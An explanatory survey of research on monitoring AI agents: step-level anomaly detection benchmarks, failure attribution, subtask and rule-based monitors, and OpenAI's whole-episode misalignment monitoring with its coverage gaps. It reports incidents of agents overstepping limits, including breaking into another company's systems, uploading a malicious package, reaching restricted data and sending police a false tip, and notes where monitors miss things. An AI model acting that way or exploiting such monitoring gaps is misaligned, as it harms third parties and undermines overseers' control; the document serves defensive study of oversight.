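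Felicia and colleagues explain that the text patterns had an unfair advantage on familiar material and that the clean episodes were unusually hard for the judge. This accounts for the patterns' better result, but it explains less clearly why the judge missed so many more bad episodes. The judge's error rates evidently depend heavily on the test material. The timing result is more reliable, because the judge's detections were timely more than twice as often as the patterns' on both sets.

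On the development episodes, the judge's Early Intervention Rate was 52% when the judge read only the current step, 59% when it also read the five previous steps, and 55% when it read the whole history. The rate fell from 71% in episodes of three to eight steps to 47% in episodes of fifteen to twenty.

### What counts as in time

StepShield counts a detection as timely if it comes within three steps of the divergence, which is lenient when the first bad action does the damage. If an agent deletes a database at step 10, an alarm at step 13 still counts as timely. On the development episodes, 59% of the judge's detections came within three steps of the divergence, but only 34% came within one.

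Other tests set different deadlines for an alarm to count. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an alarm only if it comes before the first hazardous step, while *StepSafe* (2026) counts one that comes at or before the step where the harm occurs.

In the earlier example, an agent reads a confidential file in step 5 and sends the contents to an outsider in step 40. If step 5 is the divergence point, an alarm at step 20 is fifteen steps late by StepShield's rule. The same alarm is in time by the other two rules if testers label step 40 as the hazard. An alarm at step 2, before the agent has done anything wrong, gets no credit in StepShield but full credit in the other two. Measures that reward such early alarms should therefore be reported with the false-alarm rate on normal episodes.

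### Inserting errors at known steps

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a monitor to name the faulty step so that the agent can return to it and try again. Such training needs many episodes with a known error location. The researchers made them as follows:

1. They took successful episodes from 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical environments, and removed those with faulty reasoning.
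2. They chose a step, usually in the middle, and inserted an anomaly.
3. A language model wrote the rest of the episode as if the anomaly had really happened.
4. The chosen step became the label, so nobody had to search for the error.

In an anomalous episode, the agent makes an error that causes the task to fail, wastes effort on a loop or detour, or continues when the task is already finished or impossible. The dataset has 63,484 episodes, half anomalous and half original. People who checked 500 of the labels agreed with the marked location of the anomaly in 94.5% of cases.

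Liu and colleagues then tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 90% of this data and tested it on the rest. They measured detection by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous episodes. A model gets credit for localization only if it gives the exact step number and describes the error in words that resemble the label.

| Model | Detection, macro-F1 | Exact localization |
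|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, untuned | 64.2 | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 70.4 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 67.9 | 5.8% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B, tuned) | 81.8 | 53.8% |

Without tuning, the models could often tell that an episode contained an anomaly but almost never met the standard for localization. Requiring models to describe the error lowers scores considerably. In preliminary tests without this requirement, Liu and colleagues got localization scores of about 71.5%, but found that models often guessed the right step number without identifying the fault. The stricter measure excludes these guesses, but it may also penalize untuned models for wording a correct answer differently, because it compares characters rather than meanings.

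Localization also transferred less well than detection to new kinds of tasks. When Liu and colleagues left the simulated physical environments out of the training data, detection on those tasks barely changed, at 83.1 compared with 83.8 after full training, but exact localization fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. A monitor can apparently learn general signs of trouble from other domains but needs more specific knowledge to find where the trouble began. After tuning on the full data, the larger Qwen3-8B had a macro-F1 of 79.0, slightly below the smaller model's.

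### Rolling back to the step before the error

TrajAD is meant to check an episode at regular intervals. If it reports an anomaly at step *t*, the system rolls back to the state after step *t* − 1 and lets the agent try again.

Suppose an agent makes an error at step 12 and the monitor checks the episode after step 15.

| Step that the monitor names | State restored | Steps to redo | Error removed? |
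|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | After step 11 | 4 | Yes |
| 8 | After step 7 | 8 | Yes |
| 14 | After step 13 | 2 | No |
| None, so the agent restarts | Beginning | 15 | Yes |

If the monitor flags a step after the actual error, rolling back to that step leaves the error in place, and the agent may build on it again. Flagging too early a step wastes some good work but still removes the error. A designer who expects the monitor to miss by a few steps could therefore roll back a little further than the flagged step.

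Rollback, like Caper, works only where the system can restore an earlier state. Liu and colleagues measured detection and localization on recorded episodes, but did not measure how often a rollback saved a task.

### Finding the cause of natural failures

Researchers who study *failure attribution* start from an episode they know failed and look for the step responsible. This is easier than live monitoring in that the model can read the whole episode and doesn't have to decide whether anything went wrong.

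*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The dataset labels each failure's *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

The best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and a different method was best for finding the step, at 14.2%. The next table gives the results of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 58 failures of Magentic-One, a hand-built system with longer logs.

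| How the model reads the log | Right agent | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.4% | 43.1% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first error | 33.6% | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the error | 44.0% | 6.9% | 36.2% |

Reading the whole log at once works best for identifying which agent failed and roughly where, while reading one step at a time works best for finding the exact step, though no method does this well. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined the two by finding the agent first and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised accuracy on the exact step to 12.3%, but used more tokens than the two methods together. For logs of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three basic methods was close to zero.

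Newer methods are much better on the same data. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces the handoffs between agents backward from the final result and gives the model details of only the steps that contributed to it. With three recent models, this method found the exact step in 45% to 47% of all 184 failures and 28% to 33% of those from the hand-built system. Giving full details of every step lowered accuracy, so selecting the context helps even when the model can read everything. The models were given the correct answer to each task, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

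Errors remain difficult to locate in longer episodes. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps. Its method found the exact step where the error occurred in 24.1% of cases and came within five steps in 37.4%. In the median episode, another 48 steps followed the error. A monitor that waited until the end of the episode to flag the error would typically leave all of those steps to check or redo.

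### Auditing an unfinished episode

A live monitor can't use an episode's outcome as evidence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read an unfinished episode after every step and decide whether to continue or raise an alarm. When it raises an alarm, the model also identifies the faulty step and the responsible agent.

Part of the training uses pairs of unfinished episodes that differ by a single step. The correct answer is to continue if the episode stops just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm if it includes the error. This teaches the model to change its answer at the error itself. A second training stage rewards the model for identifying a step close to the correct one.

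The data contain about 2,300 episodes, with both inserted and natural errors. The next table compares AgentForesight with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general model tested. Exact-step F1 is the F1 score for naming the right step.

| Measure | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-step F1 | 66.4 | 46.6 |
| Average distance from the true step, in detected episodes | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |
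| Bad episodes with the right step named | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Safe episodes with any alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |

The two models find the right step almost equally often, but AgentForesight, whose training also included safe episodes, raises far fewer false alarms.

However, the 2.4% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues excluded successful episodes with any invalid tool call or any step that strayed from its goal. Real agents often make a small mistake and correct it, and the test doesn't show whether the monitor would flag those episodes.

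AgentForesight's results on Who&When are also hard to interpret. It identified the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages fit 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that each covers only the episodes that the model flagged. If so, both models found about the same number of errors, and AgentForesight scored higher because it picked the wrong step less often.

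*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much worse models perform when they can't read the rest of an episode. Its 596 episodes average 24 steps and concern dangerous mistakes that agents make without any outside attack. In one example, a hotel address lookup fails, and the agent gives the customer an invented address.

On complete episodes, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 80.3 for detection, compared with 91.0 for trained people. Wang and colleagues then cut off each bad episode right after its first risky action and mixed in unfinished safe episodes. The best score fell to 64.4, mostly because models judged too many of the bad episodes to be safe. Models may therefore detect some errors in complete episodes by recognizing the consequences rather than the errors themselves.

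Models were poor at locating mistakes even when they had the complete episode. A step they named counted as correct if it was within three steps of an actual mistake. The best F1 was about 61, and it fell below 38 when the model also had to identify which of twelve kinds of mistake the agent had made. People scored 90 on the first task and 73 on the second. Allowing the models more reasoning made little difference.

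### What generated episodes leave out

Inserted errors allow precise measurement because the tester knows where the error is and can compare the episode with a good version. They also make the task artificial in several ways.

Inserting an error may leave detectable traces in the surrounding steps. In StepShield, a model wrote each bad episode with the misbehavior and its step already decided. The earlier steps could therefore contain hints of it, and an alarm before the divergence point may sometimes be a response to a real signal. In TrajAD, different models may have written the steps before and after the error, and a tuned monitor could learn to detect the change in style. The tuned monitor's lower localization score on unseen tasks is consistent with this, but a simpler explanation is that errors differ between domains.

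Quality checks can also make the data easier. Wang and colleagues kept only episodes that all three annotators accepted. This gives reliable labels but removes many of the borderline cases that would be hard for a monitor to classify in use.

Generated episodes are also short. StepShield's have at most 20 steps, so even a random alarm can't be far from the error. TrajAD's exact localization rate on inserted errors is 54%, compared with 24% in *LongRCA Bench*, but the tests also differ in length, tasks and models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of inserting errors. Natural failures are realistic, but people have to decide afterwards where each one began.

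### Whether there is a single first wrong step

People often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every such step in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For instance, one expert might expect the agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code.

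Kim and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When come from assuming one correct answer, rather than from a lack of ability in the models. Their evidence supports only part of this. Experts can disagree about which steps contributed to a failure and still agree on which was the earliest decisive one. The task on which the models did well was also easier, since it only required ranking suspicious steps in an order similar to the experts' combined ranking.

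*LongRCA Bench* gives more direct evidence, because its annotators had to choose the earliest decisive error. When two people labeled the same episode, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. They agreed on the responsible role in 66.1%. Given this disagreement, the method's 24.1% looks less poor, although experts settled the disagreements before the test. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a smaller difference between agreement on the agent (0.72) and agreement on the step (0.64), measured before the annotators discussed their labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

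Some disagreement comes from different definitions. Suppose the phone company's agent copies a wrong number into its notes at step 6, prepares the transfer at step 15 and carries it out at step 20. A developer who wants to fix the agent should start at step 6, where the error begins. But the agent could still correct the number until step 20, which is a monitor's last chance to prevent the harm. The first visible sign may be a complaint from the other customer. *LongRCA Bench* labels the earliest decisive error that the agent never repairs, while other datasets label the point at which failure became inevitable or the first observable sign.

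In other cases, no single step is wrong. Each of the twelve goodwill credits in the earlier example is within the rules, and whether the loop becomes anomalous at the second credit or the fourth depends on the company's policy. Many of TrajAD's inefficient loops also have no single wrong step. The first move away from the goal looks like reasonable exploration until the agent returns to where it started, so a live monitor could hardly flag that move as it happens.

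An alarm can allow for this uncertainty by listing several candidate steps. Kim and colleagues got better rankings by combining the answers of different models than by running one model several times. A reviewer could start with the steps that appear in most models' answers, and an automatic rollback could return to the earliest of them.

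## Flagging subtasks: monitors that judge several actions together

Suppose the phone company lets its agent lend customers a phone during a repair, cancel repairs that customers no longer want, and close the tickets of canceled repairs. A customer books a repair, and the agent sends a loan phone. Later in the same chat, the customer's own phone starts working again, so the agent cancels the repair and closes the ticket. But the company sends reminders to return a loan phone only while the ticket is open. The company has given away a phone, although nobody authorized a gift and every action was within the rules.

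The agent never asked for the loan phone back. A monitor can detect this omission by judging the three actions together, but not by scoring each action alone.

### Where a subtask begins and ends

An agent's log shows where each action and episode starts and stops, but it usually doesn't mark subtasks, so a designer has to get their boundaries from somewhere else. Suppose the agent lends the phone in its 4th action, then answers questions about a bill before canceling the repair in its 11th action and closing the ticket in its 12th.

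- *The agent's plan.* Many agents write a to-do list before they start, and a monitor can group the actions under each item. If "arrange a loan phone" and "cancel the repair" are separate items, the boundary splits the anomaly. Plans can also be vague or change midway, and the agent under observation draws the boundaries itself.
- *Handoffs between agents.* When one agent delegates work to another, the log shows exactly where that work starts and ends. Claude Code's auto mode uses this boundary when it checks a second agent's finished work. But if one agent handles loans and another handles repairs, each agent's part looks complete.
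- *Fixed windows.* The monitor groups every ten actions, for example, whatever their purpose. This requires no knowledge of the task, but here it puts the loan in one window and the other two actions in the next.
- *Learned patterns.* The monitor looks for groups of actions that often occur together in normal episodes. This suits routine work, but a legitimate new task has no pattern yet.

If the first and last actions of an anomaly are *d* places apart, fixed, non-overlapping windows of *w* actions split them with probability *d*/*w*, as long as *d* is no larger than *w*. The loan and the closing of the ticket are eight places apart, so windows of ten actions split them 80% of the time, depending on where the first window starts. Starting a new window every five actions reduces this to 60% but doubles the number of windows to judge. Moving the window forward one action at a time, as in host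 intrusion detection, ensures that some window contains both actions, but it requires as many judgments as scoring every action.

Longer windows split fewer anomalies but include more unrelated work, such as the questions about the bill.

### Judging intent from a series of subtasks

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how well language models recognize harm that appears only when instructions or actions are combined. The researchers wrote 50 harmful agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment. They presented each task both as a whole and as a series of subtasks that seemed harmless individually. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 50% of the tasks when they were presented whole and 10% when they were split, so a model that judges one request at a time is a poor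 safeguard against this kind of harm.

The researchers then used existing language models as monitors to infer from the subtasks whether the user's intent was malicious. The best accuracy was 86%. Monitors were significantly less accurate on the subtasks than on the stated goal, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the series also contained unrelated harmless subtasks. Rewording the monitor's instructions or combining several monitors didn't reliably help, and more capable models weren't consistently better monitors.

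An accuracy of 86% would not be enough for most deployments. If errors were equally common on malicious and harmless tasks, the monitor would flag 14% of harmless ones. If one task in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The drop caused by unrelated subtasks resembles dilution, although the monitor reads text and doesn't average scores. Condensing the record before judging it may help. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes parts of the record and then works from the summaries. This raised the share of malicious tasks that monitors detected, and the stronger of two monitor models, Claude 4 Sonnet, gained more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That measure doesn't include false alarms.

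### Learning the normal groups of actions

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns subtasks from records of normal work. It uses only the order, inputs and outputs of tool calls, which a company can record at a network gateway without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

One of their test agents directs patients to the right hospital department. It looks up the patient's symptoms, analyzes the description, and then consults one or more departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may consult orthopedics before psychiatry or after it. A monitor that learned whole runs would need both orders in its training data.

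TraceAegis avoids this in three stages:

1. It assigns each tool to a level. The symptom lookup is on level 1, the analysis on level 2 and the departments on level 3. Tools on the same level are interchangeable in order.
2. It splits each run into *execution units* that pass through the levels once. The run above becomes "lookup, analysis, orthopedics" and "lookup, analysis, psychiatry".
3. A language model summarizes the normal conditions for each type of unit. For example, knee pain or arm pain may lead to orthopedics.

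The splitting greatly reduces what the monitor has to learn. The test agent has 18 departments, so there are 306 ordered pairs of departments it could visit but only 18 types of unit.

To check a new run, TraceAegis splits it the same way. It flags the run if the steps in any unit are in an unfamiliar order, such as a department before the symptom lookup. Otherwise, a language model checks the content against the learned conditions and flags the run if, for instance, foot pain led to the ear, nose and throat department. TraceAegis therefore scores small groups of actions but flags the whole run. The groups can overlap, as in the example, where both units contain the same lookup and analysis.

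This way of splitting can hide an anomaly that no single unit contains. If the phone company's agent looks up a customer, checks the account and grants twelve goodwill credits, each credit can form a normal unit with the lookup and the check, even though the number of credits is anomalous.

### Detection and false alarms in TraceAegis

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the clinic agent and another that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each agent's data set has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs have steps in an unfamiliar order, and the other half have steps in a familiar order but with the wrong content.

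The false-alarm rates below assume a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, which is consistent with the published precision, recall and accuracy. "Alone" means the language model judged the run without TraceAegis.

| Agent and language model | Abnormal runs found, alone → with TraceAegis | Normal runs flagged, alone → with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% → 97% | 2% → 8% |
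| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% → 96% | 5% → 3% |
| Clinic, Gemma-3-27B | 76% → 93% | 52% → 36% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% → 93% | 2% → 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% → 93% | 4% → 7% |
| Purchasing, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% → 86% | 5% → 1% |

TraceAegis found many more anomalies with every model, but in three of the six cases it also raised more false alarms. A model alone might also have found more anomalies if the researchers had let it flag as many normal runs. The results for DeepSeek on the clinic data and for Gemini on the purchasing data are the most convincing, because detection rose while false alarms fell.

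The runs are also short. Normal runs average 4.7 calls in the clinic and 9.0 in purchasing. Abnormal clinic runs average 3.4 calls when the order is unfamiliar and 6.6 when the content is wrong, so length alone gives a monitor some information.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's system for finding software vulnerabilities. The system normally works in five stages, the last two being a test of the program and a report. During a security exercise, the company's staff created 140 runs with anomalies in the sequence of stages, such as a report written before the test. TraceAegis detected 132, or 94%. It checks recorded runs, so its alarms help an investigator but come too late to stop the report. The order check could in principle run live, by testing whether each new call continues a known unit.

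### Rules that connect several actions

A company that knows which combinations of actions it wants to prevent can write rules for them. Cisco released a language for such rules, Project Quarry, in October 2026. In an example from Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, an agent is allowed to read a file of credentials and to send requests to outside servers, but Quarry raises an alert if the agent sends an outside request within four steps of reading the file.

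A longer window lets the monitor connect events that are further apart, but it also causes more false alarms by linking unrelated events. Suppose 5% of an agent's ordinary actions contact an outside server, independently of what came before. After the agent reads credentials for a legitimate purpose, the chance that at least one of the next four actions triggers the rule is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With a window of forty actions, it is 87%.

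Quarry rules can also use classifiers and language models to judge the content of a step. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* that Cisco already uses Quarry in one of its own security products. In a major incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which looked ordinary. Cisco hasn't tested the rules on the real logs of this incident, and has only worked out from the published timeline where the rules might have raised an alert.

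Other systems connect actions by what they refer to instead of by how close together they are. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call against rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". This rule requires that an earlier lookup of the customer succeeded, however long ago, and that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C runs the check while the agent's model is still writing the call. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate a different call.

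On simulated retail and airline tasks, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and in 100% with it. The rate is 100% by design because Agent-C allows no call that breaks a written rule, but it doesn't cover harm that the rules don't describe. The share of tasks completed within the rules, which better tests whether Agent-C blocks too much, rose slightly from 71.8% to 75.2%.

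### Rules about what an agent must still do

In the loan phone example, the problem is an action that the agent left out. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, cover such omissions by translating a company's manual into *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events. Their example is a manual for booking business trips. One rule requires the agent to check the distance before booking:

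¬(train booked ∨ flight booked) **W** distance checked.

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and **W** stands for "weak until". The agent must not book a train or a flight until it has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it is never allowed to book. The rule applies separately to each pair of cities, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

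Other rules forbid flights under 500 km and allow business class only for urgent trips with no economy seats left. An agent that has to arrange a trip from Toronto to Chicago then proceeds as follows:

| Step | Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Book the trip | Blocked, because the agent hasn't checked the distance |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allowed; the result is 700 km |
| 4 | Book a flight in business class | Blocked, because the trip isn't urgent |
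| 5 | Book a flight in economy class | Allowed |

Another rule makes the booking an *open duty*, which the agent must complete at some point. MENTOR prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, and suggests a call that would make progress.

For the loan phone, a similar rule would forbid the agent from closing a ticket until the customer has returned any phone lent under it. The rule itself defines the subtask, which starts with the loan and ends with the return, so the questions about the bill don't matter. MENTOR keeps only the requirements that the rest of the episode must still meet, so it doesn't need to reread the whole history.

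Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs complied with the manual and completed the task. With GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, success rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, success on retail tasks rose only from 23% to 26%, which could be chance.

On one set of tasks, agents using Google's Gemma 4 succeeded 51% of the time without a monitor, 72% with MENTOR, and 28% with DynaGuard, a language model that judges tool calls. Anand and colleagues found that agents often repeated a blocked call when a monitor gave them no alternative. Part of MENTOR's advantage may therefore come from its suggestions rather than from better detection.

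A language model translates the manual into MENTOR's rules, and no procedure guarantees that the translation is correct. Another language model converts the task and any free-text results into events that the rules can use. If it misreads a distance, the monitor will check the wrong value, even if the rule is correct. In the tests, this second model cost at most 1.2 US cents per task, and MENTOR added negligible delay.

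### A larger unit or a wider context

A monitor that judges the three loan phone actions as a group has the same information as one that judges only the last action but reads the other two as context, so either could detect the anomaly. The action monitor can stop the ticket from being closed, while a monitor that waits for the subtask to end can flag the anomaly only after the ticket is closed. But the group monitor makes fewer judgments, so it can have a higher false-alarm rate per unit without raising more false alarms in total.

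Agent-C and MENTOR show that a monitor can detect a combination of actions while still flagging only one. Both check a proposed call together with the earlier actions in the history, and block only that call. Fraud monitors do the same when they use a card's recent totals to judge each payment.

StepShield varied only the context, and the judge's timing was better with five earlier steps than with none or with the whole history. This fits the finding that unrelated subtasks make intent harder to judge.

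TraceAegis makes the opposite comparison, changing only the scoring unit while keeping the alarm unit and the recorded data the same. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues removed the split into execution units, the F1 with GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic data fell from 0.948 to 0.499. By the same calculation as before, the monitor then flagged about 74% of normal runs. Without any learned rules, GPT-OSS-120B had done better than this, with an F1 of 0.865. In one case, a rule learned from whole runs mixed up visits to three departments and left out one of them. The smaller units helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether they made new runs easier to judge or only made the rules easier to learn.

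A cleaner experiment would have one model judge the same episodes one action at a time without context, one action at a time with the earlier actions as context, and in groups of actions. For a fair comparison, the tester would set each version's threshold to flag the same share of normal episodes.

Testers also have to define what counts as a correct alarm when an anomaly covers several actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses a *harm window*, which runs from the first harmful commitment to the action that achieves the harmful goal, and gives credit only if the monitor's first alarm falls inside it. Testers then don't have to choose one correct action, but they still have to decide where the window starts. In the earlier landline transfer example, it could start when the agent copies the wrong number into its notes or only when it prepares the transfer.

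Whatever triggers the alarm, a reviewer needs to know which actions belong together. In the loan phone example, an alarm that listed only the closing of the ticket would look like a mistake. Antipov explains that Quarry's alerts therefore list the operations that matched the rule, so a single action can trigger an alarm that lists the whole group.

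## Flagging whole episodes: OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents

A monitor that judges complete episodes doesn't have to identify where one subtask ends and the next begins. The loan phone, the canceled repair and the closed ticket are all in the same record. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews whole episodes from the coding agents its employees use. *Misalignment* here means an agent acting against the intentions of its user or the company.

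### What the monitor reads

OpenAI's monitor is a strong language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking in March) that reads everything the agent saw and did in an episode, including its tool calls and written reasoning. It assigns a severity level, and the more serious cases go to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI has several models, including older ones, review each episode, partly because a model might fail to report misbehavior by a copy of itself.

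Some agent behavior makes sense only when read as part of a long record. In one case, a user's automated job had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent started replying with instructions to delete the user's login keys. A monitor that scored single messages could have flagged such a reply, but a reviewer needs to see the earlier requests to understand it. OpenAI attributed the behavior to extreme confusion rather than a serious attempt to manipulate the user.

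Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, while OpenAI includes the reasoning because it may reveal what the agent was trying to do. But the reasoning can be wrong. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic lists disregarding such evidence as one of two recurring problems in its incidents. A monitor that read only the reasoning would find an innocent explanation, so it also needs the tool results.

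Reading each episode once also takes less compute than rereading the history before every action. If a 20,000-token episode is divided evenly into 50 actions, reading the history up to and including each action covers 510,000 tokens in total, about 25 times as many as one reading at the end. Reusing computation from earlier readings reduces the difference. A company that reviews only finished episodes can therefore use a stronger model with the same compute.

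### At most one moderate alert in 10,000 episodes

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that by March, OpenAI had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of episodes. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden plan.

Even if the total was only ten million episodes, 1,000 alerts would be one per 10,000 episodes. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. Over five months, 1,000 alerts is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate.

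Even if every alert at this level had been wrong, the monitor would have falsely flagged only about 0.01% of normal episodes. The company in the earlier example, where one episode in 1,000 was bad, needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct.

But a low alert rate doesn't determine precision. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests. If 100 of the other 400 were real misbehavior, precision in ordinary work would be 25%. If 300 were real, it would be 75% at the same alert rate.

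The alerts are also counted by conversation, while the total is counted by episode. If a conversation can contain several episodes, the share of episodes affected could be somewhat higher than one in 10,000. The count of moderate alerts excludes any milder ones, which may also take up reviewers' time.

### How many bad episodes the monitor misses

OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with problems that employees had reported through other channels. The monitor had flagged all of them and found additional cases. This is encouraging, but the reports don't include all bad episodes.

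Suppose there were 100 bad episodes, employees reported the ten most obvious, and the monitor flagged those ten and 30 of the others. The monitor would have flagged every episode that employees reported and many that they didn't, but it would still have missed 60.

The number of reports also matters. If the monitor catches 10 out of 10 reported cases, its true detection rate for cases of that kind could still plausibly be as low as 74%, compared with 97% if it catches 100 out of 100. Neither result applies to misbehavior that employees wouldn't notice, such as hidden plans, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the cases for which OpenAI reserves its highest severity level. The absence of alerts at that level could mean that no such cases occurred or that the monitor missed them.

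Reviewers can also look for missed cases by examining a random sample of episodes that the monitor didn't flag. If they check 3,000 carefully and find nothing wrong, the share of bad episodes among all unflagged ones is probably below 0.1%. But 0.1% of ten million episodes is 10,000, ten times the number of moderate alerts. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to rule out rare failures, though it is good at finding common ones. To test for rare failures, testers need known examples.

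OpenAI has since added both kinds of test. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses. Recorded incidents are realistic but include only what someone has already discovered. Simulated attacks can cover new kinds of misbehavior but may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

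### Coverage

OpenAI reported in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The monitor can't flag episodes in that unmonitored traffic.

Outside researchers later made their own estimate. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week study by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. The two had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They studied the system as it stood on July 21, before changes already in progress were complete.

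Cross (2026) reports the resulting estimates in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*. The share of internal traffic eligible for monitoring was 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It was only about 75% to 94% for agents that used OpenAI's stronger models through its Responses API, a general interface for programs, and the true figure could lie outside that range.

The 99.9% and 75% figures cover different traffic at different times, so readers can't use the figure for coding agents to judge how well OpenAI monitors all its internal agents. If a monitor catches 90% of the bad episodes it reads, and bad episodes are equally common everywhere, it catches about 68% of all bad episodes at 75% coverage and 85% at 94% coverage. "Eligible" traffic includes only traffic that the monitor could receive, so the share it actually reviews may be lower. Claude Code's auto mode has the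 same problem with file edits that skip its classifier.

### Where the delay comes from

The time between a bad action and a person's response includes waiting for the unit to finish, for the monitor to score it, and for someone to act on the alarm. Only the first wait depends directly on the unit's size.

Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder ten minutes into a two-hour episode. The table compares several monitors, all of which recognize the deletion as wrong. The times are invented and don't include how long a person takes to respond.

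| What the alarm names | When the monitor runs | Wait for the unit | Wait for the score | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | Half an hour after the end | 110 minutes | 30 minutes | 140 minutes |
| Episode | Every ten minutes, on the record so far | Up to 10 minutes | 1 minute | Up to 11 minutes |
| Action | Twelve hours later, on stored logs | None | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Action | Before the action runs | None | A few seconds, while the agent waits | None, since the monitor blocks the deletion |

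An alarm about an episode can therefore come earlier than an alarm about an action. Sadhuka and colleagues' monitor, for instance, flags an episode while it is still running. But a monitor that reads an unfinished episode lacks some of the evidence that makes the episode an attractive unit to flag, and models in *HINTBench* did much worse without the rest of the episode.

### A false police tip, found after 72 days

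Late on the evening of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real, unsolved killing. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found the record in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

In an automated test, the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about the killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

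Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that these instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for the forbidden actions might have allowed the false tip. To recognize the problem, it would have had to account for the harm a false tip can do to an investigation.

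Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached restricted data or got around limits on fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. The tip had little impact partly by luck, because the police system had flagged it as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. The police still called the delay "unacceptable".

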